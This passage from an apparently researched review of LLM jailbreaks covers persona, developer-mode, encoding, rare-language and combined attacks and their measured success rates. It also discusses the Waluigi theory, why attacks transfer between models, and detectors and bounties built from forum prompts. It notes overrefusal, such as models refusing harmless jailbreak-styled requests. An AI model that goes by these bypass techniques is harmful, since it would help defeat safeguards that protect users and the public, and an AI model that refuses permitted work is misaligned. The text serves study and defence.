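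One prompt can use both weaknesses, for example by asking for a character and an unusual output format together. This explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as the prominent one but describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

### What the 2023 tests measured

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including four popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so the companies already knew about these cases. They read the answers themselves and counted a success whenever the model responded on topic.

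| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Best role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer-mode prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Encoding alone | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Largest combination of techniques | ineffective | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The encoding row is the best evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 looks safe there largely because it could not read the encoded requests, which left 91% of its responses unclear. GPT-4 could read them, and answered about a third of the time. The model's greater capability created the weakness, so better models are not necessarily safer by default.

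The researchers tested competing objectives by comparing two simple jailbreaks, each with its own control. Telling GPT-4 how to begin its answer worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was neutral. Rules that discouraged the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, while the reversed rules worked on none. With only 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight answers, but both are in the direction the theory predicts.

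Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and they report that every role-play attack on it failed. However, their own results show that a developer-mode variant worked on 9% of requests, or about three of the 32. Claude also refused a harmless question when it came inside one of these prompts, much as GPT-3.5 would do in November when asked to add one and one. Some of the other methods still worked on Claude, and at least one of them succeeded for every request.

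Combining techniques made them much more effective. On Claude, three simple techniques worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests, but together they worked on 66%. Even if the three had succeeded on entirely different requests, they would have covered only 54%, so the combination must have worked on some requests where each technique failed alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

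Wei and colleagues also ran their three strongest methods on 317 more requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude, so the result does not depend on the original 32. The study has two weaknesses. The researchers did not score the quality of the answers, so an on-topic answer may be wrong or useless. They also had no access to the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

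### The forum's own theory

A few months earlier, Cleo Nardo (2023) had offered a different account in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety. It starts from simulator theory, the idea that a language model imitates the processes that produced its training text, including real people and fictional characters. On this view, a prompt narrows down who is likely to be speaking, and the polite assistant is one more character, which appears because the developer has made it the most likely speaker.

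Nardo claimed that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The post calls the well-behaved character Luigi and its inverse Waluigi, after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's Mario games. It gives three reasons, which Nardo regards as versions of one. Text that states a rule often goes on to describe someone breaking it, a character takes a lot of information to specify but very little to reverse, and stories with a hero tend to have a villain. On this account, DAN was the rebel that ChatGPT's training had made easy to find, and a user brought it out by addressing the chatbot the way people address rebels in fiction.

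The post's boldest conjecture is that chatbots drift towards the Waluigi and stay there. A rude answer shows that the speaker was never Luigi, but a Waluigi can also answer politely while pretending to be him. Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile.

Commenters objected with a calculation. Suppose Luigi always answers A, Waluigi answers A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after n of them the chance that the speaker is Waluigi is 1/(2^n + 1). The chance of ever seeing a B is then 50%, however long the conversation goes on. Others replied that a model can only read a limited amount of text. If it sees only the last ten answers, the chance of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear.

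This defence works only for a very short memory. With 50 answers in view, the floor would be about one in 10^15, and no conversation with a chatbot lasts long enough for that to matter. Nardo accepted that the collapse was not inevitable, and suggested that the Waluigis that survive training are those that hide well from the start. The calculation doesn't rule out that version, but it is much harder to test, because a perfectly hidden Waluigi gives the same answers as Luigi until it reveals itself.

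### What researchers found inside the models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles and recorded its average internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes to produce its next word. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. Reviewers and consultants resembled it most, and bards and ghosts least. The ordering was very similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair.

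The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles. A model's position on this axis roughly measures how close the model is to its usual character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports comparable patterns for individual character traits.

To test whether a model's position matters for jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question. The persona prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. When the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the assistant end, the rate fell significantly. The model then mostly gave harmless answers rather than refusing. This is stronger evidence than a list of successful prompts because the researchers changed the position and the behaviour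 changed with it.

Lu's tests, however, put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator normally writes. When Wei and colleagues tried one Jailbreak Chat persona on GPT-4, it worked on 53% of requests as a system prompt and on none as a user's message. Someone typing into a company's chatbot would probably succeed less often than in Lu's tests, whereas someone running an open-weight model can write the system prompt too.

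The forum theory's general picture of an assistant as one character among many has held up well. Lu and colleagues applied the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet gone through assistant training. When pushed towards the assistant end, these models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly or helpful. So the assistant seems to inherit much of its character from helpful people in the text the model first learned from. They conclude that later training only loosely tethers the model to that character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general version of this picture, in which a model learns to simulate many characters and later training elicits and refines one of them.

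There is also some evidence that stories in the training text affect the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on stories containing characters with opposing behaviours, the assistant took on the behaviour of whichever character was more like an assistant. This fits the Waluigi part of the theory less well, because a reader of Nardo's post might have expected the assistant to take on the antagonist's behaviour.

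The conjecture about drift has less support. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous answer. The researchers infer that position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on where the model was before. This counts against a state that traps the model, because a practical question would not easily bring the model back from one. But the test is indirect, since the study measured distance from the assistant persona rather than rebelliousness, and the conversations were short.

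The far end of the axis doesn't look much like a Waluigi either. Models that the researchers pushed far from the assistant became mystical and theatrical, or claimed to be human and invented a birthplace. They did not usually become devoted rule-breakers. In another experiment with Qwen, angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon led to a markedly higher rate of harmful answers to the next question. Leaving the assistant character makes harm possible, but the likelihood of harm depends heavily on which character replaces it.

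Neither the forum posts nor the persona experiments test the central claim, that training for a property makes its opposite easier to bring out. A test would have to measure how easily users could elicit the opposite before and after the training. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study the claim mathematically. They represent a model as a weighted combination of smaller agents, each a probability distribution over outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, strengthening a Luigi (the desired persona) brings out a Waluigi (its opposite), and that drawing out the Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more, to a first approximation, than reinforcing Luigi alone. These theorems apply to a simplified model, and a chatbot may not satisfy the assumptions.

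The limited evidence on jailbreaks points against Nardo's Waluigi effect, the theory that training a model to behave one way makes the opposite behavior easier to elicit. When Anthropic apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, role-play jailbreaks nearly stopped working on it. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a forum reply from September 2023, argues that the effect should not hold for simple properties already present in the training text, which is one reason to expect exceptions. Nardo could answer that the training removed only the crudely rebellious personas. But if the theory is right, there should be some cases where training made the opposite behavior easier for users to elicit.

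Simulator theory explains fairly well why persona jailbreaks work, but it explains little about encodings. A request in Morse code involves no character, and nearly all the methods that beat Claude in 2023 also worked without one. LessWrong's summary page, *Waluigi Effect*, therefore goes too far in counting most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect.

### Why a jailbreak travels

Forum users regularly reused prompts from one chatbot on another, and a few of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost every time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is slightly surprising, since the companies train their models separately and keep the details secret.

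*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why some attacks transfer between models by separating attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal activity. Imagine two networks that give identical answers to everything but store their intermediate results differently, as two maps of a city can agree on every street while one has north at the top and the other has east. A text that fools one network must fool the other, because they compute the same function. But if the second network's internal arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, an attack that nudges the internal numbers is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right one. The average size of the nudge's effect on the second network, as a share of its effect on the first, is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal dimensions. For H = 4,096, that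 is a little over 1%.

Real models are only roughly alike, but the experimental results went in the predicted direction. Attacks on a language model's internal activity almost never worked on other models. Researchers also developed text attacks on pairs of models and tried them on 14 others. These attacks worked on anywhere from none to all of the harmful requests, with some sign of better results where the models shared the same underlying language model. Forum users can only type text, so the attacks they find are at least of a kind that can work on other models.

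Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when jailbreaks transfer between models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open-weight models, with ten answers to each of the 10,329 inputs. A jailbreak's strength was its average score over the ten answers, and its success was the best single score. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. Similarity was the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either.

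Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and no pair of very similar models showed poor transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The researchers then trained one model to copy another's answers to harmless requests only. This raised one pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the copy then worked better on the original.

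The original model never changed in this experiment, so it did not become weaker. The copy became a better guide to which jailbreaks would work on the original. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text and that mismatched generalization does not fully explain them. They may be right about the flaw, but the results fit mismatched generalization fairly well. If two models represent inputs in similar ways, their refusal training could easily leave similar gaps. All 20 models were open-weight, so extending the results to ChatGPT or Claude is an inference.

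Lu found that three separately developed models arrange roles in nearly the same order. This suggests why personas in particular would transfer between models, since a prompt that moves one model away from its assistant character may well do the same to the others. Transfer still fails when one developer has trained against a family of jailbreaks and another hasn't. The best Jailbreak Chat prompt in Wei's tests got answers from GPT-3.5 on 97% of requests and from Claude on none.

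### What weakened, and what did not

Persona jailbreaks first became less effective on the big commercial chatbots. They worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and hardly at all on Claude v1.3, and the popular forum prompts largely stopped working on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. Popular personas are relatively easy to defend against because developers can collect them from the forums and train on them. But *The Assistant Axis* shows that persona jailbreaks still work on open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025.

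The decline of encodings is harder to document because the low success rate that Gasmi and colleagues found in 2025 averages encodings with many other ways of rewriting a prompt. A developer can in principle block a known encoding by adding examples of it to the safety training, but each more capable model may be able to read encodings that earlier models could not. Wei and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in one simple cipher, but that its successor might.

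Safety classifiers should help more against personas than against encodings. A classifier that reads the finished answer does not have to stay in character or please a user, so it does not face the conflict that a persona exploits. This is part of why Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model. A smaller system cannot flag an encoded message that it cannot decode, so Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. The early classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested on forum prompts helped little, though later ones were considerably stronger.

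Lu and colleagues tried a repair inside the model. Their method, activation capping, takes the model's internal activity h and the axis v, and applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If it falls below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. If the starting rate was between 65% and 89%, though, about 26% to 35% of attempts would still have worked.

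A more ambitious approach is to change the first stage of training, which Wei and colleagues suggested might be necessary to resolve competing objectives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts moral reflections by a single defined assistant into the training documents, so that later training can attach the chatbot to a character that already exists. This might make personas less effective as jailbreaks. It would not obviously help with a request in an unfamiliar code, unless the character's values also carried over to text that looks nothing like those documents.

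Closing one route leaves the others open because most fixes have targeted specific prompts rather than the general causes. Training against DAN teaches a model to recognise DAN, but the model still has to follow instructions and play characters for novelists and teachers, and it can still read many more kinds of text than it has been taught to refuse in. Users can also combine techniques. Thirty techniques give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and although most of them would be useless, a developer can't train against each one separately, while a forum with thousands of members can try many of them.

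## How researchers turned forum prompts into data and detectors

Developers can collect the prompts that users post and train defences on them. The 2023 collection by Shen and colleagues became a common source, and later researchers used it to train models, test them, or both. A DAN prompt posted on Reddit could therefore end up in the training data of one safety classifier and the test data of another.

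### From posts to labelled data

A forum post needs a lot of work before it can help train a detector, a safety classifier that looks specifically for jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime*, published in April 2025 by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, describes that work most fully. They started with 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks in Shen's dataset, and removing duplicates left 2,674. They then dropped 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT, mostly long stories meant to draw explicit content from weakly protected models, because these could not be combined with other requests. After checking the remaining 1,600 or so by hand, they kept roughly 900 universal jailbreaks, a third of the de-duplicated total. The rest included narrow jailbreaks, harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, and notes telling users how to use a prompt.

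Shen and colleagues wanted to describe what people shared. A detector needs examples in the form a chatbot would receive, and most forum prompts lack the harmful question. The Berkeley team therefore calls Shen's labels inadequate for training detectors, which doesn't mean that two thirds of them were wrong. The team gave each prompt that lacked a question a different one from other datasets, so that a detector could not do well by memorising the questions.

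Most of the researchers' jailbreaks came from the voting site Jailbreak Chat. The Internet Archive had saved 188 dated copies of the site's data in 2023, which contained 76 usable prompts. The researchers used these to simulate ten jailbreak attempts a day for ten months, or 3,000 in total. They assumed that half of the users were novices, who picked prompts in proportion to net votes, and that the other half were trend followers, who picked prompts in proportion to how fast votes were rising. To represent ordinary use, they added 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, after finding and relabelling 54 jailbreaks among them.

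The paper describes the result as a dataset of real user interactions, which is a bit of an overstatement. About three quarters of the jailbreaks are simulated draws from 76 texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average, with a different question at the end. Shen and colleagues also saw no updates to the site after May 2023, so much of the later change in this part of the data probably comes from votes moving between old prompts, and real jailbreaks may well have changed faster.

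### How quickly a detector goes out of date

The researchers trained a detector, built on the small three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model, on the first month of this data and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They compared it with two detectors that they retrained weekly. One learned from correct labels for all earlier prompts, which would be far too expensive to collect in practice. The other labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on those labels as if they were correct.

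| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, blocking 1% of harmless prompts | Jailbreaks caught, blocking 0.1% of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. At the stricter setting, the detector trained once would miss about 42 jailbreaks, and either of the retrained ones would miss about three. Even at this setting, each detector would block about 1,000 harmless requests, roughly one for every jailbreak, which is why the researchers care so much about keeping the false alarm rate low.

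Retraining a detector on its own labels worked here because the prompts changed slowly, so last week's detector could still label nearly all of this week's correctly. It worked much less well when the researchers started with only a week of human labels. With 0.3% of harmless prompts blocked, the self-labelling detector then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly, almost the same as with no retraining (95.5%). With correct labels, it caught 99.8%. Smaller models also gained little or nothing from their own labels, though they did very well with correct ones. A company that wants to spend less on labelling should therefore probably still pay for the first month of human labels and avoid using a smaller model.

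The Berkeley team built a second system, active monitoring, which detects jailbreaks based on what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, attaches ten other harmful questions to it in turn, and sends each combination to a small model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

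The two systems differ most on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested both systems on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that use software to generate jailbreaks. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, the self-labelling detector caught 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN, while active monitoring caught 79% and 51%. But active monitoring can act only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to blocking a request.

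### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and other universities, takes its jailbreaks from chat logs instead of forums. The researchers wanted to know which tricks ordinary users try without being asked to attack a chatbot. They searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations, for exchanges that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. They then ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

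The researchers then broke these prompts into tactics. They read about 200 prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand, then gave the definitions to GPT-4, which searched the whole set for the same tactics and any new ones. It found some that nobody had systematically documented, such as hiding a request in humour. GPT-4 recorded about 105,000 uses of tactics, and the researchers' software grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

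That number needs some caution because it depends on how similar two definitions must be for the software to merge them. The researchers also found the richest set of tactics in chat logs, while Shen's forum prompts yielded 510 clusters. But they analysed 25 times as many chat prompts and found only 11 times as many clusters, and the forum prompts contained slightly more tactics each, 6.6 against 6.3. Chat logs are a much larger source, but it isn't clear that their users are more inventive than forum users.

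The researchers then used a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The rewritten requests became part of WildJailbreak, a training dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones that resemble them, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless requests written in the same style. To measure the dataset's effect, they trained versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on general instructions with different safety data added.

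| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmful requests in jailbreak form answered | Success rate of Shen's forum jailbreaks | Harmless requests in jailbreak form refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
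| WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

With all four parts, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any more of the harmless ones. It lost 1.3 points on one test of general ability and improved on another. Without the harmless examples, it refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It had evidently learned to refuse prompts because of their style, and GPT-3.5 seems to have done the same when it refused to add one and one. The result in the last column rests on only 250 test prompts, but a jump from about four refusals to 136 is unlikely to be due to chance.

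In the third row, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on the researchers' own test but 14.0% of the time on the forum prompts. The same software had made both the training data and the researchers' test, so the forum figure is probably the better guide to how the model would do in use.

### Learning from a single example

Weekly retraining relies on a steady flow of examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a defence could learn from a single example. The work, done partly at Anthropic, notes that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Since nobody knows how to build a model that resists every attack, the researchers suggest watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind quickly.

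In one study, researchers gave a defence one successful example of each of six published attack strategies. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts. Averaged over three chatbots, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attempts with the same strategies, and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. In the encoding test, for example, the classifier was trained on attacks written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or as numeric character codes, then tested on attacks in Morse code.

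The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers trained the same classifier on repeated copies of the single example, but only about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but Peng and colleagues concede that this result probably looks better than it should because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat.

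The attacks in this experiment came from research papers. A forum could supply the single example just as well, if a developer finds it in time. Peng and colleagues think the approach works best if most of the people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use strategies similar to those of malicious users. It offers little protection where one harmful answer can do serious damage, because it can adapt only after an attack has succeeded.

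A commercial system works on the same principle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Shenzhen security company, updates the classifier it sells to banks and other businesses. Its staff collect new techniques from customers, their own red teaming, research papers and security forums, and write at least 30 examples of each. Language models use these to generate about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Updating by hand took staff 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and their main tests use the company's own traffic, so independent tests might show weaker results.

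Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 2% of the harmless ones.

### How long it took from post to paper to defence

The time between a forum post and a defence is harder to establish than these figures suggest, because people rarely record when they first tried a technique. The earliest paper Peng and colleagues cite on rare languages is an October 2023 study of multilingual jailbreaks by Yue Deng and others. The table gives the best available dates for three families of jailbreak.

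| Family | First traceable public post | Earliest known paper | Earliest known defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | December 2022, DAN on r/ChatGPT (firm to the month) | July 2023, Wei and colleagues (firm date, perhaps not the first) | November 2023, GPT-3.5 update (firm); Claude possibly by July 2023 (inferred) |
| Encoding | No dated post; in use by about January 2023 (not firm) | July 2023, Wei and colleagues (firm date, perhaps not the first) | November 2024, Peng and colleagues (firm date, experiment only) |
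| Rare language | No dated post | October 2023, Deng and colleagues (firm date, perhaps not the first) | Not established |

Only the persona row supports a real estimate of the delay. At most about seven months passed between the first DAN post and a paper explaining why such prompts worked, and about eleven months before a measurable change in GPT-3.5. Even here, the starting date is uncertain because users were posting "evil" versions of ChatGPT before DAN.

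The date for encodings comes from Inie's interviews with early jailbreakers, who already used them. But those interviews were not public posts, and the preprint appeared only later in 2023. A company may also have trained its model against encodings long before Peng's experiment without telling anyone.

Rare languages seem to be the hardest of the three to defend against. The only threat that Sangfor's system could not close was an attack in a rarer language, and the company's staff had to take over after the system failed twice. Ming and colleagues explain that the language models writing the training examples are weak in such languages. A jailbreak can therefore succeed in a language that the chatbot understands only moderately well, while nobody has an easy way to produce good examples for the defence.

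### Do these defences only learn past attacks?

Forum prompts are already old attacks by the time researchers collect them. An obvious objection is that a defence trained on them will keep recognising DAN but miss new attacks.

Several results suggest that training on known jailbreaks gives limited protection against unfamiliar ones. The Berkeley detector caught few of the machine-generated attacks it had not trained on. In the WildTeaming experiment, a model trained on older public safety data, which included Shen's forum jailbreaks, became much more resistant to those jailbreaks but hardly more resistant to other disguised requests (71.0% to 67.7%). The training data also included other material, so the comparison isn't clean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the success rate of Llama Guard, Meta's widely used safety classifier, fell by 20% to 60% on jailbreaks that were not in its training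 data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop in accuracy. Young tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, including 500 from Shen's collection, and on 145 new prompts. The most accurate classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the classifiers had seen some of the public prompts in training.

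This probably exaggerates the problem. About 600 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, mostly ordinary conversations that are easy to classify correctly, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts also present harmful requests as business or research, quite unlike forum jailbreaks, so a classifier can fail on them even if it never memorised anything. One of the ten classifiers, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop is not inevitable.

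*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme result with a similar weakness. A popular detector scores a perfect 1 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts. But Young describes that set as plain harmful and harmless requests, so a detector that looks for attack techniques might reasonably find none there.

Other evidence suggests that detectors can catch variants of known attacks. After nine months without an update, the Berkeley detector still caught about 94.5% of jailbreaks, although the repeated texts in that dataset must have helped. Peng's classifier blocked most of the altered strategies after one example of each. Ming and colleagues also tested their classifier on other researchers' published attacks that used the same three techniques (role-play, classical Chinese and mathematical notation). It scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on a measure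 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

Sangfor's results also show the rough limits of this ability to generalise. Training on one form of attack helps a great deal with other versions of that form but only slightly with a different one. Over five updates aimed at other threats, the classifier's score on requests disguised in mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69. The sixth update, which included examples of that technique, raised it to 97.

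The objection is about half right. These defences learn families of attack, and forums are mainly useful as a source of new ones. How much that matters depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Most people who use a jailbreak are probably copying a popular one, and a classifier trained on last month's forum posts should stop many of them. It gives much less protection against someone who designs an attack with the classifier in mind, a case the Berkeley team explicitly leaves out. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, an alarm that monitors all incoming prompts and signals a need for review or retraining when the mix of attacks changes. This would alert a company when its examples were out of date, but the company would still need to find new ones.

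### Credit and consent

This research gives little credit to the people who wrote the prompts. Shen and colleagues reported only aggregate results, did not try to identify anyone and released an anonymised dataset. Their ethics boards did not class the work as research on human subjects, because it used public data and involved no contact with the posters, so nobody asked the 803 account holders for consent. *JailbreaksOverTime* credits Alex Albert for Jailbreak Chat and cites a Reddit post under its poster's username, but doesn't credit the users who submitted prompts to the site. In the WildTeaming study, GPT-4 turned users' prompts into general descriptions of tactics, which have no individual author to credit. The study's ethics statement discusses the risks of releasing the dataset, which the researchers planned to restrict to people with a valid reason to use it, but not the consent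 of the people whose chats they mined.

There are good reasons to leave names out. A hobbyist linked to a jailbreak might lose an account or a job offer, and it would be hard to decide whom to credit for a prompt like DAN, which at least four users helped write or develop. But early jailbreakers took care to credit one another, and most posters already use pseudonyms. A researcher could cite a post by the poster's username, as academics cite any other source, and leave out anyone who objected.

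Consent is a more serious problem for the Discord prompts. Shen and colleagues describe all their data as publicly available, yet some of the Discord users had asked others to keep prompts off public sites. The published dataset may have spread some of those prompts further than their writers wanted. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's product isn't obviously entitled to keep it quiet, and the defenders clearly benefited from seeing the prompts. However, users who find their prompts in a public dataset may move to closed groups, and researchers would then lose the examples their detectors need.

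## How developers used the crowd: patches, public challenges and paid reports

At first, developers learned from jailbreakers mostly by reading the same forums as the researchers. From 2023 they also invited people to attack their systems on agreed terms, and paid some of them. These arrangements differ mainly in who may take part and how much the public learns afterwards.

| Channel | What goes in | What the developer does | What comes out |
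|---|---|---|---|
| Watching forums | public posts and users' reports | trains the model or a classifier to block them | a patch, often unannounced |
| Public challenge | attacks from anyone on a test system | sets questions, grades answers, pays prizes | winners and success counts |
| Invitation-only bug bounty | detailed reports from vetted people | checks each report and pays for it | fixes, sometimes a paper |
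| Open contest run by outsiders | attacks on several companies' models | supplies the models | a dataset, report or benchmark |
| Hiring or contract work | a jailbreaker's skills | directs the work | mostly private findings |

### Watching the forums and patching

The November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 is the clearest early patch. Anthropic has since been more open about wanting material from the forums. In May 2025 it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, as long as they produced information related to biological threats (Anthropic, 2025). *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for its standing bounty, lists a central, legitimate channel for such reports among the programme's four aims. But the bounty pays only for novel jailbreaks, so someone who passes on a Reddit post probably earns nothing.

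Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a patch. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic trained a new classifier on this behaviour in about two weeks, while a US government order kept the model offline. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the patch affects programmers who have never tried to jailbreak anything. Amazon's researchers were professionals, but a report from hobbyists on Reddit would go through the same steps, perhaps more slowly.

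A patch may also fail without the developer noticing. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article relaying a piece in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who worked with a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. He reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. He later tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He says the company did not answer his reports. The article gives one person's account secondhand. Because a model's answers vary, Anthropic could have tested the fix in good faith and seen the jailbreak fail by chance.

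Developers also can't patch jailbreaks they don't know about. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't fix them. Developers pay for reports partly to give these people a reason to disclose what they find.

### The 2024 bounty

Most public information about paid jailbreaking concerns a single defence, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained largely on examples that a language model has written. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model then writes requests and answers of both kinds, and software translates and rewords them. Anthropic also gives a model descriptions of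 known jailbreaking techniques and asks it for new attacks, so the training data probably includes some of what the forums discovered. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty that Anthropic ran in 2024 through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, selecting them on available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part, including professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the report answered.

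A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer for relevant detail. Entrants learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could then try again once.

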